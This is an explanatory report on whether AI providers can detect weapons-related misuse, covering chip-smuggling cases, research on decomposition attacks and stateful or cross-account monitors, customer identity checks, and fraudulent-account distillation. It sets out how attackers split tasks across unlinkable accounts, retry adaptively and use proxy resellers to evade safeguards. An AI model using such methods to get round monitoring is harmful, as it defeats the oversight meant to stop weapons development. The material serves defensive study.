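In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian company, in the name of a company in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certificate that the servers were not going there, and paid more than $20 million in advance. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* puts the order at 232 servers worth $61.8 million, citing a purchase order from December 2023, so the order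 may have changed.

In January 2024, before a compliance review, English asked the server company to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread. The company replied that Zheng's business was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. According to CRN, the chip maker's employees expressed suspicion, and the server company put the order on hold and refunded the money.

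In April, English allegedly returned with a second Thai company, requested 500 more servers, and provided another signed certificate. That order also failed. CRN says the chip maker is probably Nvidia. Nvidia told the magazine that the case "shows that our due diligence process works well".

The supplier's checks did work on these two orders, but the buyers were easy to catch. They copied their partner in China into the correspondence and named a Thai customer that nobody could verify. In private messages they discussed the documents they had faked, and Zheng told Kelly not to mention China when recruiting others. CRN believes the server company was Supermicro. In the larger smuggling case involving Supermicro's servers, the buyer allegedly had better paperwork and help from inside the supplier.

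The suppliers were suspicious, and in early 2024 the Commerce Department also received an anonymous email about English's company, with screenshots of the correspondence. But the arrests came two years later, after border officers had detained Kelly's phone at Newark airport.

### What brought the cases to light

| Case | Method | What the buyer declared | What exposed it | What had already arrived |
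|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabta | False purpose, with orders split among suppliers | Drug factory in Hong Kong | Specialists' doubts in 1985; intelligence and an informant in 1988 | Most of a chemical weapons plant |
| Karni | False purpose | Hospital in Soweto | Informant | At least one controlled oscilloscope; later, 66 disabled switches |
| Supergun | Split orders, false purpose | Petrochemical pipe | Supplier's doubt in 1988; customs seizure in 1990 | 44 of 52 barrel sections |
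| Khan network's Malaysian parts | Split orders, false purpose | Oil and gas parts for a Dubai company | Intelligence, then seizure of the cargo | Earlier consignments |
| Cadence | False customer | CSCC | Supplier's lawyers | 56 exports worth $45.3 million |
| TSMC and Sophgo | False customer, which Sophgo denies | Sophgo's own chips | Teardown | Chips in a Huawei product |
| Zheng, Kelly and English (alleged) | False customer | Two Thai companies | Suppliers' doubts; informant | Nothing |

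In four of the seven cases, someone at a supplier or on the project had specific doubts or evidence. The clues were ordinary, such as a secret building site, a customer with no public record, or the wrong people on an email. Doubts stopped delivery in time only in the Thai case, where the staff who noticed the problem were already reviewing the order and could put it on hold. The technicians on the Chinese campus had better evidence, but their job was to repair the hardware.

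Signed declarations exposed none of the seven. English allegedly signed two false declarations. Karni balked when the French office asked him for a certificate, but he got his order by a different route through the same manufacturer. Declarations may still be useful because they make it easier to prosecute a liar afterwards and an honest middleman may refuse to sign.

In three cases, informants could tell investigators what the buyer intended, which no document from the buyer would reveal. Informants are also unpredictable. Nobody has publicly identified Karni's informant, and German customs investigators found theirs difficult to work with. He missed one meeting.

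Much of the remaining evidence depended on physical goods. Agents followed the spark gaps to Pakistan, customs officers seized barrel sections, and TechInsights opened a processor. If the drone firm from the earlier example uses a model to write its guidance software, investigators have no shipment to follow. An investigator who takes apart one of its drones may recover the code but could struggle to show which model wrote it, or for which account. But a provider can find misuse on its own service, as Anthropic did with the weapons projects it disclosed in September 2026.

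### The cases nobody knows about

All seven cases are public because something went wrong for the buyer. When a supplier believes a false purpose and no informant or intelligence service ever contradicts it, the records contain only a routine sale. The cases therefore show which methods buyers have used, but not how often those methods succeed.

Publicly exposed cases may not show which methods are most common. Suppose that 100 careful buyers use well-prepared front companies, while five careless buyers copy their Chinese partners into emails, and investigators expose three buyers from each group. Careless buyers would then account for half of the six public cases but under 5% of the attempts. A supplier that trained its staff on those cases would prepare them well for careless buyers but not for careful ones.

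The record also omits attempts that failed early. Karni gave up when the French sales representative asked for a certificate. If Khan had not pressed Karni, there would have been no case and no record that the request had stopped him. Other buyers have presumably abandoned orders when questioned, so the public cases may understate how well simple questions work. Nvidia cites the Thai orders as proof that its checks work, but this may overstate their success because Nvidia can count the buyers it stopped but not the ones it approved by mistake.

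Some of the exposed cases included earlier diversions that had gone unnoticed. In March 2003, four months before the tip about the spark gaps, Karni bought an American oscilloscope that needed a licence for export to Pakistan because laboratories can use it to develop nuclear weapons and missiles. He had it sent to South Africa and then shipped it to Pakistan. The Justice Department's account gives no sign that anyone noticed this sale at the time. Cadence's lawyers likewise found exports spanning five years.

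Investigators get a less biased sample when a government opens its weapons programme to outsiders. United Nations inspectors entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and found the supergun sections that British customs had missed. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical programmes in December 2003, which let inspectors examine the equipment. Such access lets investigators start from what the weapons makers obtained and trace it back to the sellers, including those who never had any doubts. But only a few governments have been inspected this way, after a war or a change of policy, and a small private firm that builds armed drones is unlikely ever to be.

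## Can a provider detect a forbidden task split into harmless-looking requests?

Iraq and Libya divided their weapons orders among suppliers who each saw only one part of the project. A customer who splits a task into requests to an AI model may leave every part in a single provider's records. This gives the provider an advantage those suppliers lacked, but to use it, the provider has to work out which requests belong together.

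### Judging requests one at a time

Most services built on large language models rely on stateless safeguards, which check each request on its own, according to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). These safeguards work when a request reveals its purpose, but splitting a task removes the purpose from each request. An honest engineer and a weapons maker may then send identical requests, which even a perfect filter of this kind could not tell apart.

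Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biosecurity questions that safety-trained models refused and weaker models usually got wrong. A weak model without safeguards then split each question, sent the parts to a stronger model and combined the answers. Asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly everything and gave the right answer about 1% of the time. When the weak model split the questions and used GPT-5's help, it got 51% right, though some of these were presumably lucky guesses.

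The researchers also tested Llama Guard, a filter that labels requests as safe or unsafe. They measured the probability that it would rate a random harmful request as more likely to be unsafe than a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering a forbidden question, but only 0.60 on split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

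### Keeping earlier requests in view

A stateful safeguard judges a request together with earlier ones. This is easiest when the customer sends every part in the same conversation. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* examines this case. Its dataset, DecomposedHarm, contains 4,634 harmful tasks, each with a version split into harmless-looking steps. The split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. The researchers then had a small, cheap model reassess all the steps so far whenever a new one arrived. This defence succeeded 93% of the time, and it still worked when they mixed in many unrelated tasks. They call the problem "surprisingly easy" to guard against in this setting.

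Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a harder case, in which one user spreads the parts over separate conversations. Their safeguard keeps each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and a language model judges them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller judge, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the latest ones, because ordinary requests would soon push older evidence out of a fixed window. But a large number of ordinary requests still led to many more false alarms. The drone firm does survey some crops, so its normal business would produce ordinary requests that help hide any weapons work.

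*Magnet* (2026) likewise finds that checking each session separately fails when a user builds up a harmful ability gradually. It recommends tracking what a user has become able to produce instead of inferring intent. This suits dual-use work because a provider wouldn't have to decide whether a user is lying before noticing that the account has collected most of what a guided weapon requires. The provider would still have to find out whether the user was a licensed manufacturer.

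### Searching across accounts

All of these safeguards require the provider to know which requests come from the same user. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) dropped that requirement in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They simulated hacking attacks in which a coordinating model gave each part of the job to a separate account. A standard monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of the distributed ones.

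Their own monitor scores each request for suspicion and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. When a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model checks whether the requests together form an attack. About 99% of traffic passes with almost no extra delay.

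| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 66% | 1.5% |

The cross-account monitor does better in both settings, but it catches fewer attacks when there is more harmless traffic. Conversations from real weapons programmes would be much rarer than one in a hundred. Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked spent two months attacking it. They found that differences in vocabulary could scatter one attack over several groups, so the researchers revised the design to consider related groups together.

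A more basic problem with grouping requests by similarity is that requests can belong to the same project without resembling each other. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, give the example of a harmless robotics project that involves questions about battery chemistry and sensor calibration. They therefore trained a small model to match requests by their underlying goal, and it did this better than much larger models designed to match by meaning.

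In the same study, larger models within two model families tended to give answers that were more useful to the attacker once combined. Refusals did not reliably prevent this. GPT-5.2 fully refused only 2% of the split questions and partly refused 19%, and what it did answer was often still useful. A provider therefore has more reason to detect splitting as its models improve.

### Who ends up with the answers

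Sun and colleagues ask what a provider can do when a customer leaves no reliable clue linking the requests. They distinguish a linkable group (requests the provider can tell belong together) from an "access coalition" (the party that receives and combines the answers).

Linkable groups and coalitions often differ. If the drone firm and its front consultancy have separate accounts, they form two linkable groups but one coalition. Thirty students who share a university account and never exchange answers are one linkable group but 30 coalitions. A safeguard that adds up requests by account would miss the drone firm and might wrongly flag the students.

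The central proof compares two possible worlds. In both, a forbidden task needs three answers, and three accounts with no visible connection each ask for one. The accounts belong to strangers in the first world and to one group that combines the answers on its own computers in the second. The wording, accounts, times and order of the requests are identical, so any rule the provider applies to its records leads to the same decisions in both worlds. If the provider releases all three answers, the group in the second world completes its task, but if it blocks one, it refuses an honest user in the first.

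Sun and colleagues extend the proof to anything the provider computes from those records, including suspicion scores, summaries and draft answers. A more intelligent monitor would understand the requests better, but it would still have the same evidence in both worlds. The provider needs information from outside those records, such as who the customers are or what they do with the answers.

The proof doesn't show that the two worlds are equally likely. If three new accounts ask for A, B and C within an hour, the provider might reasonably suspect that they are working together. How useful that suspicion is depends on how often honest customers produce the same pattern.

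### Why the habits of honest customers matter

To find the best result a defender could achieve, Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal one that knows exactly what each answer enables and which requests it can link, but not who combines the answers. They first assume that the attacker gets only one attempt at each step and that nothing distinguishes its requests from honest requests for the same thing.

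The defender can stop a task by blocking a single necessary step, so it should choose the step that the fewest honest customers need. Say that 50 honest customers need it. If the defender blocks that step for everyone in 20% of cases, it stops the attack 20% of the time and refuses ten honest customers on average. The general formula is:

attack success = 1 − B/D

Here B is the number of honest requests the provider is willing to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task with certainty. In the researchers' data, D was 1,998 out of 11,393 honest requests, or 17.5%. A provider willing to block only 1% of them, about 114, could stop a given task only about 6% of the time.

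The defender does much better if honest customers keep returning through the same accounts while the attacker uses new ones. It can then block one necessary step when an unfamiliar account asks for it, and few honest customers will notice. In the most favourable arrangement, this stopped every one-attempt attack while blocking about 0.8% of honest requests. When every honest customer also came through a new account, the same protection blocked 17.5% of honest requests. Across many random arrangements between these extremes, the median attack success rate was 80% when wrongful blocking was limited to 1%.

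AI providers have both long-standing and new customers. A university laboratory may keep one account for years, while a student may open one the night before a deadline. A provider can change this pattern somewhat, for example by reserving certain answers for verified customers, but a new account is weak evidence of misuse if thousands of honest people sign up every day.

### Why retries help the attacker

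Real customers can try again after a refusal, so the defender has to refuse every attempt to stop a step. Honest customers who are refused will also try again, so the same allowance for wrongful blocks has to cover more requests. Even with stable accounts, which favour the defender, and a 1% limit on wrongful blocks, Sun and colleagues calculate that attack success rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

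Part of this increase comes from counting refusals instead of customers, since one customer can receive sixteen refusals. If the provider counts only customers who never get an answer, the number of attempts does not change the ideal defender's best result. A provider might reasonably prefer that measure, because a customer who succeeds on the second attempt has lost little.

But retries also show the attacker which requests pass, while the provider cannot tell whether a refused request came from an attacker or an honest customer. If a task has four steps and each attempt at a step has an independent 50% chance of passing, the attacker completes the task about 6% of the time with one attempt per step and 88% of the time with five. In the researchers' simulations, an attacker that used a standard learning algorithm to adapt to refusals had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2%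 for one that never adapted.

A provider can stop a forbidden task from being completed in pieces by always refusing to help with one necessary step. It must then also refuse legitimate users who need that step, unless it has another way to recognise them.

### The test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues then tested practical defences on 91 artificial programming tasks related to hacking. Two commercial models refused every task when asked directly, and the attacker's own smaller model could not complete any of them alone. It could complete them by combining the protected service's answers to several separate requests. The researchers also generated 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code to test whether a defence can recognise an attack or merely refuses everyone who asks for something an attacker might need.

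The researchers capped wrongful blocking at 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated ones. They tested ten policies, including a baseline with no defence and a privileged policy that had exact information about which piece of code each request would provide. The table gives results for some of these policies on 11 task families that were new to the defences, with one attempt per step. The last row is a reference that uses information no provider has about who combines the answers.

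| Policy | Attack success | Matched honest requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter that judges each request alone | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Judge with a running summary | 2.5% | 64.7% | 0.08% |
| Judge with descriptions of known harmful tasks | 48.6% | 19.0% | 0% |
| Exact record of all answers to all users | 0% | 25.5% | 0% |
| Reference that knows who combines the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

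Every policy that stayed within both caps let through at least 99% of attacks. In a further test with many matched requests, attack success reached 100% after two attempts. On task families more like those used to build the defences, the best policy within the caps still let through 97.6% of attacks.

The judge with a running summary adapts the approach that worked well on DecomposedHarm. Each DecomposedHarm conversation contained one task, so the monitor could safely assess the steps together. When the judge had to consider requests from many people, it blocked about 80% of the attacker's requests and 65% of the matched honest ones.

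The exact record is more informative because it made no mistakes about what a request would provide. It blocked any answer that would complete a forbidden task when combined with all earlier answers to any user. It stopped every attack but also refused a quarter of honest requests, because it counted answers to unrelated users together. When each linkable group had its own exact record, an attacker with new accounts always succeeded.

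The test is less informative about the best monitor a large provider could build. Four of the practical defences used a judge with only two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The judge read only the first 400 characters of each request. The typical matched request was over 6,000 characters long and almost always began with background material, so the judge rarely reached the actual question. These limits help explain why those four defences failed, but they do not explain why the exact record failed.

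### How much wrongful blocking is too much?

A provider will also want to know what share of all honest requests it blocks. Sun and colleagues calculate this as:

total wrongful blocking = s × m + (1 − s) × u

In this formula, s is the share of honest requests that ask for something an attack also needs, m is the share of those that the provider blocks, and u is the share of unrelated requests that it blocks.

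In one of the researchers' tests, s was 4.99%. At that value, the judge with a running summary would refuse about 3.3% of honest requests (4.99% × 64.7% + 95.01% × 0.075%). The exact record, which blocked no unrelated requests, would refuse about 1.3% (4.99% × 25.5%), or about 12,700 in a million.

Another test contained far more unrelated traffic, so s was 0.061%. The exact record's total would then be 0.0155%, or about 155 refusals per million requests. The defence is no better at recognising attackers, and it still refuses a quarter of the honest people who ask for those pieces of code. Sun and colleagues warn that a provider could use the total to understate a defence's burden on honest users, so they instead report the share of matched requests that are refused.

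For some weapons, though, the total number of refusals may be the more useful figure. Many people would accept a provider refusing 155 requests in a million if that prevented a nerve-agent programme, even though some of those requests would come from toxicologists. For conventional arms, the total could be much higher. If a fifth of honest requests concerned the same engineering topics and the provider blocked a quarter of those, it would refuse 5% of all honest requests.

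To use such a record, a provider would also need a list of every forbidden task and every combination of answers that completes it. The researchers had this list because they built the tasks, but no provider has a list that covers every way of developing a weapon.

### Does the proof fit a weapons programme?

In Sun and colleagues' hardest case, the attacker can retry and can freely use unlinkable accounts, and honest customers make the same requests. These assumptions fit a short task well, but a weapons programme needs long, specialised and repeated work, which changes the odds of detection in several ways.

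The tasks in the test needed two to six answers, while a weapons programme may need thousands over several years. Splitting that work between unconnected accounts is laborious, because engineering questions often depend on earlier files and results. Each new account also adds a chance of a mistake that reveals its connection to the others. If that chance were an independent 1% per account, the provider would have about a 5% chance of finding a link with five accounts and about a 95% chance with 300.

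But if the provider has already deleted the first year's unflagged requests, it can learn little about that year from a link it finds in the second. It could keep suspicion scores or short summaries for longer, though this would somewhat reduce its customers' privacy.

Attackers have fewer honest requests to hide among when the work is specialised. When Sun and colleagues reduced the matched honest requests to about one for each attack request, the judge with a running summary held attack success to 40% on the first attempt, but success rose to 84% by the fifth. This test is closest to requests about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while requests about armed drones have more in common with the harder tests.

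Repeated work gives the provider more evidence, especially when a team returns to the same problem after a failed trial. If the drone firm keeps one account, the provider can examine its whole history. If the firm keeps opening new accounts, it will look unfamiliar each time, but Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that it may need new payment details and may leave unusual patterns in account creation. In the test by Sun and colleagues, new accounts had neither drawback. The evidence is weaker if the firm also divides its work between providers.

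The proof therefore applies most directly to a customer who needs a few common answers. A team that relies on a model throughout a long project is easier to detect, although nobody has published a comparable test of tasks that last for months.

### Twenty weapons programmes among a million accounts

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a provider has one million accounts, 20 of which belong to weapons programmes, and its detector catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

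| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 999,980 | About 1,000 | About 998,980 |

Fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts belong to weapons programmes. If the provider closed every flagged account automatically, it would cut off about 55 honest customers for each programme it stopped.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also lower than the rates in published tests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity as it generates text. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages at a setting intended to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. If 5% of honest accounts each produced a false alarm, the provider in the example would have about 50,000 false alarms. If splitting the task cut detection to 20%, as it did for the standard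 monitor in Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' test, the provider would find only four programmes, with 1,000 false alarms even at the original 0.1% rate.

If each alert takes an hour to review, about six people could check all 1,018 in a month, while 50,000 alerts would require around 300 people. If the reviewers correctly clear 99% of the honest accounts and confirm 90% of those belonging to weapons programmes, the provider would close about 16 weapons-programme accounts and ten honest ones, instead of all 1,018.

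Reviewers cannot reach that accuracy by reading the same requests more carefully, because the two-worlds proof applies to people as well as to software. They need new facts, which they can get, for instance, by looking up the company, asking for its customers' names or comparing payment records. This takes time, so the provider must either pause the account and risk inconveniencing an honest customer or keep answering while it investigates.

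Providers already combine automatic detection with human investigation. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it identified this way and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure does not show how many honest accounts its staff had to examine or how many offenders they missed.

### Split requests outside the laboratory

In August 2026, the security research group Cisco Talos reported that records recovered from criminals' computers showed them getting past models' safeguards by splitting risky work across sessions and files. Many did not need to split the work, because the model accepted a simple claim that they owned the target system or had permission to test it.

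Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations by giving Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity, which peaked at several operations a second. It banned the accounts during a ten-day investigation, but a handful of intrusions had already succeeded.

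## Can checking customers' identity stop relabeling?

When a provider cannot tell from requests alone which accounts are working together, it needs information from outside its logs, and the customer's identity is an obvious place to start. Banks have long used know-your-customer checks to verify who a customer is, who owns it and what business it is in. AI providers now make similar checks before giving customers access to some of their most sensitive models.

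### What each step establishes

| Step | What the provider learns | Route it obstructs | Who still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Whether the person or company exists | False customer; task splitting across invented accounts | A real company, or someone using a borrowed identity |
| Beneficial ownership | Which people own or control the company | False customer, if the hidden buyer owns its front | A front with an unconnected owner |
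| Line of business | Whether the company does the work it describes | False customer with no real clients; a badly chosen false purpose | A company that does both civilian and weapons work |
| Location | Where the company is and where it uses the service | False customer run from a restricted country | A front that operates from a permitted country |
| Match with restricted-party lists | Whether a government has restricted the company or its owners | False customer, if the front or its owner is also on a list | Anyone no government has listed |

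The provider verifies legal identity by comparing a company registration or government ID with official records and confirming that it belongs to the applicant. Somebody who wants ten accounts must then find ten real people or companies willing to lend their names. Even looking up an address can expose a careless front, such as the Cadence customer whose address was on a street that did not exist.

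Beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control a company, even through layers of holding companies. A provider can check a company's line of business by calling a few of its clients or asking for a professional licence. It can also compare the company's declared location with the country of its bank and the internet addresses the company connects from, though a cheap relay service will disguise those addresses.

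Searching the lists is quick, but a provider that searches only for the customer's name can miss a blacklisted parent company. The US government's Consolidated Screening List doesn't necessarily include companies owned by those on it, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2025).

The drone firm that claims to survey crops passes all five steps. It is a registered company with an office in a permitted country, its owners aren't on any list, and some farmers will confirm that it surveys their fields. It has lied only about what it wants the model for, which none of the steps checks.

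The drone firm's front, the agricultural consultancy, may do nearly as well in identity checks. If the drone firm owns the consultancy, checking ownership reveals the connection. If a former colleague owns it and the drone firm is only its biggest client, the ownership records show nothing suspicious, and the provider would have to ask who the consultancy's clients are.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

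In April 2025 OpenAI announced identity checks for organisations that wanted its newest models. The research company Forrester expected developers to have to show a government photo ID and prove that they belonged to the organisation (*OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*). It thought one aim was to tie each developer to a single organisation, which would stop one person from verifying several front organisations. But the check covers the organisation and not each user, as the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025). Once the consultancy has passed, OpenAI does not know who is using its account.

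OpenAI goes further for cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may both need to find the same flaw. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that its trusted-access programme, now called Daybreak, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Individuals must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device holding a login credential that nobody can copy to another machine.

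| Access | What the customer gets | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Standard safeguards | No Daybreak approval |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Individual verification and a security key, or separate approval of the organisation |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals from the stronger Astra; GPT-5.6 Cyber for approved organisations | Approval for the higher tier |
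| GPT-6 Cyber | A specialised cyber model | Red approval, further approval for this model and, for use through the API, connection from pre-approved internet addresses |

Organisations fill in a form for OpenAI about themselves, their professional use case and how they plan to use the access. Their answers and attestations become part of the contract. A customer can lie on the form, as on an end-use certificate, but the lie would be a clear breach of contract.

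Even after approving a customer, OpenAI blocks requests that look high-risk or too ambiguous. Approved customers may work only on systems that they own, operate or have permission to test, but OpenAI can verify a security researcher's passport much more easily than it can verify that permission.

OpenAI offers a specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, through a similar programme. In May 2026, OpenAI announced access for vetted developers and US government partners in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. It opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide that September, according to an update in *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access as one safeguard alongside the model's own behaviour and automatic protections.

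Anthropic has similar programmes in both fields, but one of its broadest identity rules concerns ownership. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies controlled by owners in countries where it does not sell Claude, such as China. The ban includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those countries. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes the ban as the first of its kind by an American AI company.

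Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives as the reason that the law in such countries can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even when those companies operate abroad. Anthropic had also seen customers use foreign subsidiaries to get around its regional restrictions.

A company's ownership is only a rough guide to what it will use AI for. Anthropic's ownership rule excludes a Chinese-owned toy company in Singapore but not a drone maker whose British shareholders are hiding a military buyer.

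The Commerce Department's currently suspended rule on affiliates would add blacklisted owners' shares together, so it would restrict a front owned 60% by three blacklisted companies with 20% each. A front with 49% blacklisted ownership would fall below the rule's threshold, although the department told exporters to treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a red flag. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes the department's warning about "opaque ownership structures" and poor ownership data in some countries. Anthropic's wording may also cover some minority owners, because it refers to control and gives majority ownership as one example.

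### The American proposal for cloud companies

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners before opening an account. Beneficial owners would include anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. The cloud company would record names, addresses, contact details, means and source of payment, and the customer's IP addresses. It would also have to make sure that its foreign resellers ran similar checks.

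The required information does not include what the customer wants the computers for. A separate part of the proposal covers reports on training large AI models, but a customer could rent machines for a smaller job without declaring a purpose.

The proposal also exempts a customer if it and all its beneficial owners are US persons. The cloud company would have to use reasonable diligence to confirm this, but the rules would then not cover an American consultancy with American owners, whoever its clients were. They probably wouldn't cover someone who only asks a hosted model questions either, because a product counts as a cloud service only if the customer can install and run its own software on it.

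The rule would require cloud companies to keep identity records for at least two years after an account closed or the customer last used it. Most records of what customers ask an AI model are kept for much less time. If an investigator found one of the firm's drones 18 months after the account closed, the cloud company could still say who had paid for the computers.

i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal had no coherent scope and gave too little guidance on what an adequate check would involve. It also argued that the department had ignored the realities of who has access to customer information. A company that sells only through resellers, for instance, may never deal with the final customer.

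The department had not finalised the proposal by March 2025, the date of the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. AGORA lists the proposal as not enacted. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025.

### Twenty-four thousand false accounts

Checks at sign-up do little if false identities are easy to get, and the best public evidence that they are comes from companies copying AI models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account.

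These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors and has long supported export controls. The three accused companies had not responded when TechInformed published its report. OpenAI similarly told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

Anthropic says the Chinese companies bought access from commercial proxy services, which resell Claude and other models through large networks of accounts, so they did not have to create all these identities themselves. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. A weapons maker could presumably buy access the same way, without filling in the AI developer's sign-up form.

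Anthropic doesn't say what an account cost. Suppose a stricter check added $100 to the price of each false identity. The 24,000 accounts would then cost another $2.4 million, which might make the people running a copying campaign reconsider their methods. A drone firm that needs five accounts would pay an extra $500.

Fraudsters most often exploited accounts for education, security research programmes and start-ups. Honest people in these groups often lack the paperwork of a large company, so a provider that wants to serve them has to accept weaker evidence. Anthropic has since strengthened its checks on all three.

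Anthropic did connect many of the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced some of them to particular researchers. With such clues, a provider is better off than in the hardest theoretical case, where nothing links the accounts. But the copiers needed a large volume of responses, and they repeated similar prompts tens of thousands of times. Five engineers asking about different parts of a drone would leave a much fainter pattern.

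### How banks add up split deposits

Banks have a much older version of the splitting problem. American banks have long had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer who wants to avoid a report might deposit $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon. If the bank knows that both deposits are by or for the same person, it must add them up and report $11,000. Splitting cash to avoid a report is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly.

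Adding up deposits works because they are all in dollars. BIS can do something similar with computing power. Its November 2026 rule on data centres adds up the capacity that linked sites provide to companies from restricted countries, as Morrison Foerster explains, so an operator cannot get under the limit by dividing the work between sites. An AI provider has no common unit for its answers, so it cannot add one about batteries to one about image recognition and see that the total has passed a legal limit on weapons help.

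Banks must also verify a customer's legal identity, which gives them a reliable way to link accounts. An AI provider can link accounts on its own service through payment details or devices, but many of its customers have never proved who they are.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks that register with the Treasury share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, and it protects them from lawsuits when they follow the rules. AI providers have no comparable protection for sharing suspicions about weapons work. Because they have neither that protection nor a duty to check identity, they mostly cannot link the parts of a project that a customer has spread across several companies.

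Banks' identity checks also have gaps. A criminal can recruit ten people to make deposits at ten banks, and each bank adds up only the deposits it knows are connected. Ownership information also goes out of date. In November 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed changes to its rules on business customers. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026), the changes would make permanent an exemption that lets banks skip rechecking a business's owners each time an existing customer opens another account. Banks could also ask for more information about owners when it would help them manage a risk.

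The exemption saves honest companies some paperwork, and the bank still knows that the new account belongs to a customer it has checked. For AI providers, though, a customer that gets a new owner is one of the harder cases. A weapons maker could buy a small crop-survey company that passed every check two years ago.

### Checking the customer as well as the order

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to that of AI providers. Many compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check the customer. When a sequence matches, they look more closely at whether the buyer has a legitimate reason to want it. For example, a university's biosafety officer might confirm that a virologist works there and has a suitable laboratory.

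Tests of these companies have found that many will ship the pieces when a customer splits up an order for a dangerous sequence.

That result matters for customer checks because a match often prompts the company to look more closely at a buyer. If the buyer avoids a match, the company may never ask the question that would expose them. An AI provider that requests credentials only after a suspicious prompt has the same weakness. It could avoid this by checking customers before they use an entire service, such as a specialised biology model, whatever they intend to ask.

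DNA companies can also check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. AI providers could write a partial equivalent for biological weapons, but not for drones, because most drone parts are also used in harmless products.

### Could providers warn each other?

If the drone firm asks one provider about navigation and another about releasing a load, neither sees the whole project. The providers might connect the two requests if they shared alerts. Anthropic already shares technical indicators of model copying with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and says that industry partners helped confirm who was behind some of the accounts.

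Sharing suspicions about weapons work would be harder. European privacy law requires a provider to have a legal basis for sharing personal data and to share no more than necessary. Contracts with business customers may also require the provider to keep their prompts confidential. A provider would therefore do better to share a company's name and the reason for concern than a year of its conversations. It could also convert bank account numbers into scrambled codes for other providers to compare with their own. This gives some protection, though a computer can often recover a short number from its code by trying every possibility.

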